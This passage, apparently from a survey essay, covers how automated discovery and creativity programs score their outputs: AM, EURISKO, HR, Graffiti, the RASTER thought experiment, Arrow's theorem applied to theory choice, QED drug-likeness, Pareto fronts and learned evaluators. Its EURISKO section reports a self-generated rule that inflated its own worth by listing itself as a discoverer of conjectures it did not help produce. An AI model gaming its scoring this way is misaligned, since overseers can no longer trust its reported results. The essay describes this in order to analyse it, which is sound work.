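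### The concepts nobody wanted

*Evaluating AM* (1978), a later version of the thesis chapter on AM's performance, counts about 200 new concepts. About 130 were acceptable, meaning a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those were significant. It calls the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One tests whether two sets are equal and inserts the answer into a third set, so that {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} give {False,5,6}. Another came from applying composition, the joining of two operations into one, to composition itself. Repeating this step produced an operation that needed five other operations as input and was almost useless.

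AM carried out an average of 1.5 tasks on each of these bad concepts, about half as many as on each of the better ones. By the end, the worth of the bad concepts was far below that of the good ones in all but two cases. So the rules separated good from bad fairly well after some investigation, but they didn't stop AM from creating the bad concepts. Lenat both wrote the rules and judged the concepts for this comparison, so some agreement was to be expected.

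In the thesis, Lenat interfered with the scoring to find out how much it mattered:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept given a worth of 200 | Same main discoveries, each taking about three times as long |
| Every worth fixed at 200 for the whole run | A delay that grew during the run, with a slowdown of about five times |
| Random choice among the top 20 tasks | About three times as long per main discovery |
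| Random choice among all tasks ever proposed, with starting worths of 200 | At least a hundred times slower |

The numbers Lenat assigned by hand were therefore not critical. In the first experiment, many concepts ended up near their usual worth because AM raised or lowered the scores as it worked. But ranking was essential, since the search slowed drastically when AM treated good and bad tasks alike. The last experiment also stopped AM from discarding weak tasks, so we can't attribute the whole slowdown to random choice. Lenat warned that the program was too improvised for exact figures to mean much.

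In another experiment, he replaced the priority formula with a count of the reasons for each task. Because the count ignored the ratings attached to the reasons, tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and AM never carried out whole classes of useful tasks that had only one or two good reasons.

It is less clear how much the user contributed. Colton and colleagues say that AM relied heavily on the user, who could signal interest in a concept by naming it. *Evaluating AM* states that all the reported discoveries came from unguided runs, and that good guidance would only have made them two or three times faster. For primes, the scores rose before the user named the concept. But in the record of AM's best run, the user supplies methods for computing divisors and square roots, so "unguided" seems to mean only that the user did not choose the topics.

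### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism and the role of Lisp

In a critique also titled *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate how AI researchers often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory they embodied, which left others little to build on. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance and, according to Colton and colleagues, questioned the accuracy of Lenat's description.

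AM's step from "same length" to numbers shows why its rules need to be described accurately. AM needed an object to represent each length. One of its starting concepts, Canonize, was an operation for finding a standard form for each list, so that two lists have the same length exactly when their standard forms are equal. These standard forms served as numbers. Lenat wrote that he had considered it unfair to include guidance that could help in only one situation. But if Canonize had little use apart from producing numbers, Lenat had supplied part of the discovery himself. To judge this, a reader needs to know exactly what each rule did and how often AM used it.

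The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a similar complaint, calling AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour. The experiments in Lenat's thesis were a start, but he decided against systematically removing individual heuristics, so the experiments don't show which rules for interestingness AM's behaviour depended on.

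Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, replied with a new explanation. Lenat had at first credited AM's success to its heuristics, and now the two of them stressed how the program represented its concepts. AM stored a concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language then common in AI research, and created new concepts by altering the code. Here is equality of two lists in simplified form:

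```
equal(x, y):
    if x or y is empty: return whether both are empty
    return first(x) = first(y) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))
```

The function compares the first items and then applies itself to the rest. Deleting the comparison of the first items, and renaming the function, gives:

```
same_length(x, y):
    if x or y is empty: return whether both are empty
    return same_length(rest(x), rest(y))
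```

Lisp's basic operations are so close to those of elementary mathematics that small changes to a useful concept often produced another useful one. For example, deleting one small part of the definition of equality produces the concept that led to numbers.

Lenat found out how much AM had depended on this when he tried to use the method to discover new heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that the same kinds of change, applied to the code of useful heuristics, almost always produced useless rules. Each heuristic in AM was a large lump of code that did not fit its subject as closely. For AM's successor, EURISKO, he designed a language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes to a slot then usually produced a meaningful rule. EURISKO worked in eight areas, including set theory, the design of naval fleets for a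 game, and three-dimensional computer chips.

This weakens AM as evidence for Boden's claim that evaluation was the weak part. If about 130 of 200 new concepts were worth considering, evaluation was easy, and much of AM's success came from the generator. When Lenat moved to heuristics, good candidates became scarce, and giving the generator a better representation to work on helped. The random-choice experiment shows that AM still needed an evaluator, but a rough one was enough.

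AM's main limitation also affected both generation and evaluation. Lenat thought the program had stalled because it could not produce new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it reached, and the same heuristics served "both to sprout and to prune", in the words of his thesis.

Evaluation failed more obviously in EURISKO. One rule the program created quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule just added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. The scoring formula rewarded every rule on that list, and once the program could write new rules, nothing ensured that a listed rule had helped make the discovery.

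Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat's AM had seemed to bring "super-intelligent machines" close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

### HR and measures that pull in different directions

HR, a program by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, evaluated concepts with a few defined measures instead of hundreds of rules. It stored each concept as a table of examples and used ten production rules to turn old tables into new ones. A single concept could often lead to about twenty others, and any two could combine into a third, so HR needed scores to decide which concepts to build on.

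Suppose HR knows only the numbers from 1 to 10. Parsimony is inversely proportional to the size of a concept's table, and applicability is the share of the known objects that the concept covers:

| Concept | Rows in the table | Parsimony | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is prime | 4 | 1/4 | 4/10 |
| n is even and prime | 1 | 1 | 1/10 |
| d divides n | 27 | 1/27 | 10/10 |

Novelty depends on how a concept sorts the objects into groups. "n is prime" and "n has exactly two divisors" sort the ten numbers in the same way, so each makes the other less novel. HR can measure a concept's productivity only after trying to build on it, as the share of those attempts that produced something new. HR also measures complexity by counting the earlier concepts used in a definition.

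Each measure captures something mathematicians care about, since they like compact descriptions and new classifications. But the concept of an even prime ranks first in this table on parsimony, and it may also score well on novelty, because few concepts apply only to the number 2. The complexity measure counts against it only slightly.

Colton and colleagues use the concept of even primes to show that programs can interpret the same measurement in opposite ways. One program might rate the concept as interesting because it suggests the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime, while another might rate it as dull because it has only one example. AM gave lower scores to concepts with few examples, while HR's parsimony measure gives them higher scores. The count is objective, but a person has to decide whether a high count is good. In HR the user also has to weight each measure, and choosing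 the weights is itself a problem.

HR measures how surprising its conjectures are. When two concepts have identical tables, HR conjectures that they are equivalent and compares how it constructed them. The fewer steps they share, the more surprising the conjecture. HR then passes the conjecture to Otter, a theorem prover, and if Otter fails, to MACE, a program that searches for counterexamples. The length of Otter's proof roughly indicates how difficult the theorem is. The results feed back into the scores, so a concept that appears in surprising theorems is more likely to be used again.

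Evaluation was much easier when the user gave HR a specific task. In one case, the user supplied the correct classification of all groups with up to six elements and asked for a formula that would reproduce it. (A group is a set with an operation similar to multiplication that obeys certain rules.) HR found a formula that counts the ways of choosing a, b and c from the group so that a∗b = c and b∗c = a. For example, there are two different groups with four elements, and the formula gives 8 for one and 16 for the other. The user could check the formula against the classification without judging whether it was interesting.

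HR's greatest success at the time of the survey was in number theory. It identified 14 sequences of whole numbers that its developers found interesting and that were missing from a large online encyclopedia of such sequences. A mathematician had already defined one of them in 1990, and the developers believed the others were new. HR also produced theorems about them, such as one stating that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. (The divisors of 16 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31, and there are 5 of them.)

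All these programs must score a concept or conjecture soon after producing it, while mathematicians may take decades to see its importance. Colton and colleagues point out that Fermat's last theorem could have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easy to prove. HR recalculates some of its scores as its theory grows, which helps, but the theory contains only what HR has found so far.

### Why Graffiti needed so little

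Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had one of the simplest tests and influenced mathematics far more than AM did. It works mainly in graph theory, where a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Mathematicians describe graphs by numbers called invariants, such as the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that no two neighbours share a colour. Graffiti generates conjectures that one invariant, or a sum of invariants, is never greater than another.

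To keep a new upper bound q on an invariant p, Graffiti requires two things:

```
keep q if   p(G) ≤ q(G) for every stored graph G
       and  for at least one stored graph G,
            q(G) is lower than every earlier bound on p(G)
```

Fajtlowicz called the second requirement the dalmatian heuristic. Suppose p is the chromatic number and the only earlier bound is the number of nodes:

| Graph | Chromatic number | Nodes | Highest degree + 1 | Edges + 1 |
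|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Path of four nodes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Star with four arms | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The degree of a node is its number of edges. The bound "highest degree + 1" holds for all three graphs and is tighter than the number of nodes for the path, so the program keeps it. The bound "edges + 1" also holds but is never tighter than both earlier bounds, so the program rejects it. The program keeps a true bound only if it is tighter than every earlier one for at least one graph.

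Further filters remove trivial conjectures, such as the claim that an invariant is no greater than itself plus 1. They also remove conjectures about a special type of graph if they hold for a wider type. Graffiti stores only graphs that have refuted one of its earlier conjectures, which keeps the checking fast. Each refutation also makes the test harder to pass.

By the time of Colton and colleagues' survey, more than 60 graph theory papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. This shows that mathematicians found many of the conjectures worth their time, but not what share of Graffiti's output was good.

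The test does not measure importance, beauty or depth. Graffiti could do without such measures because most of a conjecture's value came from its form, a bound on an invariant. Many invariants take a long time to compute, so almost any bound on one is useful, and proving it can be very hard. Fajtlowicz also supplied invariants that graph theorists already cared about. Graffiti formed new concepts only by adding invariants together, so it had few opportunities to produce anything like AM's chains of compositions. As with the grammar for Prairie houses, someone had made most of the value judgement before the search began.

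The remaining judgements suited a computer because checking whether an inequality holds for the stored graphs, and whether it improves on earlier ones, only takes arithmetic. Fajtlowicz then removed conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to specialists, who decided which to work on. So the program only had to make the list short and good enough for them to keep reading.

Graffiti's success therefore supports the conclusion that a simple criterion can work when almost everything the generator produces is the right kind of thing, but not the broader conclusion that interestingness is easy to program. The same test couldn't help choose between primes and timberlines, because it compares bounds and neither concept is a bound.

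### An absurd program that meets the criteria

Graeme Ritchie, one of AM's two critics, later proposed 18 formal criteria for assessing whether a program is creative. They are based on how typical and how good the program's outputs are, and on how those outputs relate to the "inspiring set", the existing works that influenced the program. Colton added that people must perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in the way the program works. Neither claimed that meeting these conditions was enough to make a program creative. Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* (2008) uses a thought experiment about a program called RASTER to examine whether meeting them could be enough.

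RASTER is supposed to produce recognisable black-and-white images. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels at random, picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and compares the two. If they are nearly identical, it returns the grid. Otherwise it starts again. The number of possible images has more than 47,000 digits, so RASTER would almost certainly never finish. Given unlimited time, however, everything it returned would look like a real picture.

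In this setting, quality and typicality both mean being recognisable, and RASTER has no inspiring set, so 15 of Ritchie's 18 criteria become redundant or undefined. The other three measure the average quality of the outputs, the share that are high quality, and the share that do not come from the inspiring set. RASTER scores the maximum on all three as its standard for a match becomes stricter. Ventura argues that it also has Colton's three qualities, at least nominally, with its random search standing for imagination, the comparison for appreciation, and the reliable production of recognisable images for skill.

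A second version, iRASTER, starts from a set of example images and creates candidates by mutating and combining them. More of Ritchie's criteria apply to iRASTER, and it meets six out of seven. Ventura is certain that RASTER is not creative but less certain about iRASTER.

He considers two fixes. The first requires a program to meet a variety of criteria, but RASTER already meets every criterion that applies to it. The second measures efficiency by comparing the numbers of finished works and discarded attempts. This would exclude RASTER, but a strict limit would also exclude many programs that deserve consideration, since creative work often involves chance and many failed drafts.

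RASTER's most obvious fault is that its images are near-copies of pictures on the web, and efficiency does not address this. The images count as new because the inspiring set is empty, so there is nothing in it to copy. Ventura suggests in a footnote that the program could also require a minimum difference from the matching picture, but a copy with enough wrong pixels would still pass.

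## Combining several criteria into one score

One fix Ventura considered for RASTER was to require a variety of criteria. Most practical evaluators use several, so someone has to decide how to combine them. This is easy when one candidate is best on every criterion, but hard when one conjecture is simpler and another is more surprising, because a search that keeps the best hundred candidates has to rank them all in a single order.

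Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, described the same difficulty for scientists. In this lecture, published in 1977, he named five characteristics of a good theory:

- accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations
- consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories
- scope: its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was first meant to explain
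- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated
- fruitfulness: it leads to new findings

Kuhn thought that scientists share and need these values, but that the values are imprecise and often conflict. His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred one. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in both, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the motions, while Ptolemy needed two.

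A programmer could remove the ambiguity by splitting simplicity into "little calculation" and "few circles". Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this adds another criterion to weigh against the others, so he treats weighting as the more basic problem. Kuhn concluded that no neutral algorithm exists for choosing theories, and that two scientists with the same evidence and the same values can rationally choose differently. Okasha takes him to mean that too many algorithms are acceptable and nothing singles one out.

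### Two averages with different winners

Even when two people agree on the criteria, the scores and the weights, they can disagree about the winner. Suppose two candidates have these scores on two equally important criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.57 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean (half the sum of its two scores), but B has the higher geometric mean (the square root of their product). With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one criterion always offsets a loss of 0.1 on the other. With the geometric mean, a loss matters more when the score is already low, and a zero on either criterion makes the combined score zero.

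Changing the weights can reverse either result. A wins if criterion 1 gets more than about 45% of the weight with an arithmetic mean, or more than about 60% with a geometric mean. Between those two values, the winner depends on which mean is used.

Whether to add or multiply the scores depends on whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Elegance can't make up for a false step in a proof, so validity should multiply the rest of the score or act as a filter. A melody with a dull opening may still be worth hearing for its ending, so adding seems more reasonable there.

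### Criteria that rank candidates in a cycle

Using only the order in which each criterion ranks the candidates might avoid the need for averages. Here are three imaginary conjectures, each with scores for scope and surprise and a length in symbols. Shorter conjectures count as simpler.

| | Length | Scope | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Y | 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Z | 50 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

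Suppose a search has three candidates, X, Y and Z. X beats Y on simplicity and surprise, Y beats Z on simplicity and scope, and Z beats X on scope and surprise. If the better candidate in each pair is the one that wins on more criteria, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. The final choice then depends on the order of comparison. A program that compares X with Y first, and then compares the winner with Z, ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends up with X, and if it starts with X and Z, it ends up with Y.

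Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other way also has a serious fault. His theorem is about voters choosing among social policies or election candidates, and Okasha applies it to scientific theories by putting criteria in the place of voters. In that version, a rule takes each criterion's ranking of the theories and produces one overall ranking. Arrow's four conditions become:

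| Condition | Meaning for criteria |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories |
| Weak Pareto | If every criterion ranks one theory above another, so does the overall ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion ranks those two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always decides the order whenever it prefers one theory to another |

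With three or more theories, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking, as the cycle shows. Giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third violates independence, because a new theory can change the gap in points between two old ones. Ranking by accuracy and using simplicity only to break ties makes accuracy a dictator.

Some empiricists might accept fit to the data as a dictator, meaning a criterion whose preferences always override the others. Okasha objects that real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly may be fitting the errors too. The objection matters even more in an automated search, where the generator can keep producing longer formulas that each fit the data slightly better.

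Kuhn believed that many algorithms for choosing between theories were acceptable. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice, Arrow's theorem implies that none is. Yet scientists do seem to choose between theories rationally, so Okasha looked for a condition to give up.

### Using more than rankings

The economist Amartya Sen had already shown that the impossibility in social choice can disappear when the rule uses numerical scores instead of rankings. A ranking leaves out how much better the first candidate is than the second, and whether one voter's gain is larger than another's loss. The rule must be able to compare scores between voters, because meaningful differences within each voter's scores are not enough. In a search, this means comparing a loss of simplicity with a gain in scope.

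Okasha's clearest example for science is the Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of noisy data. It measures fit by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a fit of −40, and a more complicated curve with five has a fit of −38. The line scores higher, at −42 compared with −43 for the curve. The formula counts each parameter as equal to one unit of fit, and its supporters have mathematical arguments for that weighting.

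Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that such cases are rare. For example, when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. The Akaike criterion also ignores scope and fruitfulness, and it may only be possible to rank theories by fruitfulness, not to measure how much they differ. Okasha's other example, Bayesian inference, multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence. Stegenga asks how simplicity and the other virtues would determine those probabilities. Any algorithm for turning virtues into probabilities would face the original problem of combining several criteria.

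Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that this way out is only sometimes available, but argues that the criteria need not all share one scale. It is enough for each to have its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, as length does. One can then compare percentage changes, such as a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy.

Rescaling a criterion doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks the candidates, but it can change how the arithmetic mean ranks them. Doubling every score on criterion 2 raises the arithmetic mean of A to 0.75 and that of B to 0.85, so the winner changes from A to B. The geometric means both rise by 41%, and B stays ahead. The geometric mean is therefore safer when the units are arbitrary, provided that zero really means "none". Someone still has to choose the weights and decide whether low scores deserve such a heavy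 penalty.

### Morreau's objection

Michael Morreau raised another objection to applying the theorem to science. One of the theorem's conditions is that a rule must handle every possible ranking. That makes sense for voters, who could have preferred a different candidate. But given theories can be ranked by simplicity in only one way, because a theory with two circles per planet could not have had fewer circles than a theory with one. A rule for choosing between them therefore doesn't need to handle any other simplicity ranking.

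Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, uses a small model of science to count the pairs of rankings that two criteria can produce. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two criteria could in principle produce more than two billion pairs. In the model, where simplicity is fixed and fit depends on the data, at most 511 pairs can occur.

Okasha accepted this point in 2015 but noted that a similar impossibility can hold with far fewer combinations. He did not know whether it held when one criterion's ranking is fixed and the other can rank the theories in any way. The economist John Weymark had worked out a special case for him, in which neither criterion allows ties. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but in any group of three theories, one criterion alone decides at least one of the comparisons.

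Another result in Morreau's paper matters more for a search program than his objection does. A programmer writes one rule before the candidates exist, then applies it to thousands of them. The rule treats two candidates alike if the criteria rank them alike, whatever the candidates are. Morreau proves that if the candidates are varied enough to show every pattern of rankings among three, such a rule must either have a dictator or sometimes overrule unanimous criteria. Each conjecture has a fixed length, but a generator can supply short conjectures with wide scope, long ones with narrow scope, and everything in between. So fixed criteria may protect an astronomer with two or three theories, but not a program that uses only rankings.

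Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes grades as a middle way between rankings and numbers. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, using one scale from "excellent" to "poor". Infinitely many rules then satisfy close relatives of Arrow's conditions, and Boyer-Kassem favours one that compares the middle grades. In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives these grades:

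| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

The middle grade is "good" for both, and Ptolemy wins the tie because his other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. The method also requires "good" to mean the same for accuracy as for simplicity, so whoever assigns the grades has to compare the criteria. Because the method compares middle grades first, a candidate can win despite one disastrous property, which would be dangerous for drugs.

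### What remains for a programmer with numbers

A program that has numerical scores can use a weighted mean, and Arrow's theorem doesn't forbid it. But the numbers must carry more information than the rankings they came from. The three conjectures above show how easily a programmer can add information that isn't there. Both of these formulas turn length into simplicity, and both rank X first, Y second and Z third:

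| | Mean score if simplicity = 1 − length/100 | Mean score if simplicity = 10/length |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Z wins with one formula and X with the other. Unless the programmer has a reason to think that going from 10 symbols to 20 should lower the score by 0.1 or 0.5 points, the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of formula.

Independence can also fail in a program that uses numbers. Programmers often rescale each criterion so that the worst candidate in the current batch gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose we add to A and B from before a candidate C that is worse than B on both criteria. If C scores 0 and 0.5, the rescaled means are 0.50 for A and 0.83 for B, so B wins. If C scores 0.5 and 0 instead, they are 0.77 for A and 0.63 for B, so A wins. C can't win in either case, but its scores determine which of the other two does. Fixing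 the ends of each scale before the search starts avoids this.

Arrow's impossibility can therefore be avoided when scores are comparable, but Kuhn's problem remains. Many formulas then satisfy Arrow's conditions, and someone must still decide how much scope is worth a given loss of simplicity. HR's users made that decision by setting the weights.

### QED and the beauty of molecules

A widely used formula in drug chemistry, which combines eight properties, illustrates these choices. Chemists had long used Lipinski's rule of five to judge whether a molecule looked like a plausible drug. According to *Current Trends and Challenges in Drug-Likeness Prediction*, the rule sets four limits, including a molecular weight of at most 500, and a molecule passes if it meets at least three.

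A pass-or-fail rule treats a molecular weight of 300 the same as one of 499. In *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs* (2012), Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues warned that such rules may encourage chemists to let properties drift up to the limits. They proposed a graded score from 0 to 1, called the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED).

QED builds on desirability functions, which Harrington introduced in 1965 for manufactured products. Each function converts one measurement into a score between 0 and 1, and a geometric mean combines the scores. The method isn't specific to chemistry. *Quality of Medicines Commonly Used in the Treatment of Soil Transmitted Helminths*, a survey in Ethiopia, used it to combine four measurements of tablet quality. A product with one completely unacceptable measurement would get a total score of zero.

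For QED, Bickerton and colleagues took the curves from 771 approved oral drugs. They counted how often each value of a property occurred among the drugs and fitted a lopsided hump to the counts. The curve for molecular weight peaks near 305, for example, and falls away on both sides. The formula is:

```
QED = exp( (w1·ln d1 + ... + w8·ln d8) / (w1 + ... + w8) )

d = desirability of a property, between 0 and 1
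w = weight of that property
```

Here is the calculation for aspirin, with the published curves and weights as the chemistry software RDKit implements them:

| Property | Aspirin | Desirability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 180 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Preference for oil over water (log scale) | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 4 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
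| Polar surface area (Å²) | 64 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Rotatable bonds | 2 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Aromatic rings | 1 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Structural alerts | 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

Aspirin scores 0.55. It loses most of its points for being unusually light and for having two structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists associate with toxicity or unwanted reactions. A weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers would be 0.64, and a geometric mean with equal weights would be 0.67.

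Bickerton and colleagues tried many sets of weights and averaged the 1,000 sets that gave the scores the most information content, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They didn't get the weights by asking chemists how many alerts they would accept in return for a better molecular weight. Their method makes it easier to tell molecules apart by their scores, but it doesn't show that an alert matters nineteen times as much as a hydrogen-bond acceptor, as the weights imply.

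*Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods* describes it as an advantage of QED that one poor property can be tolerable if the others are close to ideal. QED is more tolerant than one might expect from a geometric mean because its curve for molecular weight levels off at about 0.03 instead of reaching zero. A molecule that was far too heavy but ideal in every other way would still score about 0.52, almost the same as aspirin.

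Bickerton and colleagues compared QED with the opinions of chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca, who had said which compounds they would be willing to work on. The average QED was 0.67 for compounds they found attractive, 0.49 for unattractive ones and 0.34 for those they considered too complex. These averages are in the right order, even though the formula was built from approved drugs and not from these opinions. But an average over a large group is a poor guide to a single molecule, and chemists disagree with each other too much for any formula to match all of them.

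QED works less well as the goal of a search. Several of the properties are whole numbers, and with the published curves and weights no molecule can score above about 0.948. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a molecule generator trained to maximise QED, whose best three molecules scored 0.948, 0.947 and 0.946. The starting database of existing molecules already contained some that scored 0.948. Once a search reaches the ceiling, QED gives no basis for choosing among the top molecules. None of the eight properties measures whether a molecule binds to the intended protein or whether anyone can make it.

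People who design drugs with generators therefore combine QED with other scores, and must again choose a formula for doing so. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* took the arithmetic mean of QED and a score for how well a molecule fits its target. Under that formula, a molecule scoring 1.0 for fit and 0.2 for QED ties with one scoring 0.6 on both. The geometric mean inside QED doesn't prevent this, because the arithmetic mean uses only the final QED score.

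Another response is to change the desirability curves, as *QEX* does. It keeps QED's eight properties but fits the curves to molecules known to act on a particular protein or protein family. It was better than QED at picking out inhibitors of specific targets. This fits Walton's point about categories, since a property unusual among drugs in general may be normal among drugs for one target.

### Pareto fronts

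A search can also put off the choice of weights by keeping the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the earlier example, A and B are both on the front because each is better than the other on one criterion. A candidate that scored 0.5 on both criteria would not be on the front, because B would dominate it.

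Everyone who accepts the criteria and the scores should be willing to discard a dominated candidate, whatever weights they prefer. The formula for converting length into simplicity doesn't change which candidates are dominated, as long as shorter conjectures always score higher. The front uses only rankings, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't rank every candidate against every other. X, Y and Z from the cycle are all on the front, which doesn't determine which of them is best.

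The front can also keep candidates that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three candidates on the front score 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.45 and 0.45 on two criteria. Whatever the weights in an arithmetic mean, one of the lopsided candidates gets at least 0.5 and beats the balanced one, so someone who only tried different weights would never find the balanced candidate. With a geometric mean and equal weights, the balanced candidate wins by 0.45 to 0.3.

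The drawback is that the front grows quickly with the number of criteria. For 1,000 candidates whose scores on the different criteria are unrelated, probability theory gives these average sizes:

| Criteria | Candidates on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 8 | 537 |

If a search used as many criteria as QED has properties, more than half the candidates would be on the Pareto front. Real criteria often overlap, which makes the front smaller, but conflicts between them make it larger. The front also includes extreme candidates, such as a conjecture that is shorter than all the others but has no other merit.

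An evolutionary search that keeps 100 candidates per round must then choose among the survivors in some other way. NSGA-II, a widely used method that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, favours candidates in the least crowded parts of the front. This keeps the selection varied, but it also adds variety as a criterion, and nobody has shown that the least crowded candidates are the most useful.

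Someone eventually has to pick a candidate from the front. This can be easier than setting weights in advance, because the person can look at real candidates and see how much scope they gain for each loss of simplicity. Their choice also narrows the range of weights they could be using. If their preferences follow a weighted arithmetic mean, choosing B over A means they give criterion 1 less than about 45% of the weight. If their preferences follow a geometric mean, the same choice shows only that they give it less than about 60%.

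## Learning the criterion from past judgements

When someone picks one candidate over another, the choice is evidence of their weights, even if they never state them. A learned evaluator is a model trained on many such past choices to predict which candidate people would prefer. Nobody has to write the criterion down, and judges can contribute verdicts they can't explain. Choung and colleagues collected the Novartis chemists' choices between molecules to train such a model.

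### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It allows for inconsistent judges, because it predicts how often one candidate beats another. Its main assumption is that odds multiply. If a listener prefers melody A to melody B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1. The rest follows from that assumption:

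```
odds(i over j) = P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)

assume   odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k)

choose any candidate r as a reference and define
         strength(i) = odds(i over r)

then     odds(i over j) = odds(i over r) × odds(r over j)
                        = strength(i) / strength(j)

so       P(i beats j) = strength(i) / (strength(i) + strength(j))

with s = ln(strength):
         P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))
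```

If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 3 and A's is 6. The model predicts that A beats C six times out of seven (86%), even if nobody has compared them. Real choices rarely fit such numbers exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

A search also has to score candidates that nobody has judged yet. The usual solution is to calculate the score from features of the candidate. Take A and B from the discussion of averages, which scored 0.90 and 0.30, and 0.60 and 0.55, on two criteria. Suppose the judges choose B over A 70% of the time. They also choose a candidate with 0.8 and 0.4 over one with 0.4 and 0.4 in 80% of trials. If the score is a weighted sum, the weights are:

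```
0.40·w1            = ln(80/20) = 1.39   →   w1 = 3.47
0.25·w2 − 0.30·w1  = ln(70/30) = 0.85   →   w2 = 7.55
```

Criterion 1 therefore gets 31% of the weight. A single choice of B over A showed only that criterion 1's share of the weight was below about 45%. The calculation needs more choices when there are more features. A neural network can also replace the weighted sum and take the candidate itself as input.

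The model gives each candidate a single number, so it can't represent a cycle like the one among the conjectures X, Y and Z. If every win in the cycle is equally frequent, the best fit gives all three the same score. If the judges' choices are pooled, the model, like an average of verdicts, also can't distinguish judges who are unsure from judges who disagree with each other.

### GenJam's listener

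GenJam, a program that John Biles presented in 1994, shows why people wanted learned evaluators. It used evolutionary search to improvise jazz solos. Biles had no formula for a good phrase, so a person listened to the solos and typed "g" for good or "b" for bad as they played. A four-bar phrase at a moderate tempo lasts about eight seconds, so a run that scores 100,100 phrases, like the loop in the first section, would take more than 220 hours of listening.

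Biles called this the fitness bottleneck. In 1996 he and two colleagues trained neural networks on listeners' ratings, hoping to use a network's ratings in place of a listener's. The networks did not predict ratings of new music well enough for this to work. A description of a phrase's notes may leave out what the listener responded to, such as how the phrase follows from the one before.

Biles eventually removed the evaluator. A later version of GenJam combined existing jazz phrases in ways that kept them musical, so its output was acceptable without ratings. Like AARON and the Prairie house grammar, it had what counts as good built into the generator.

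### Citations as a source of choices

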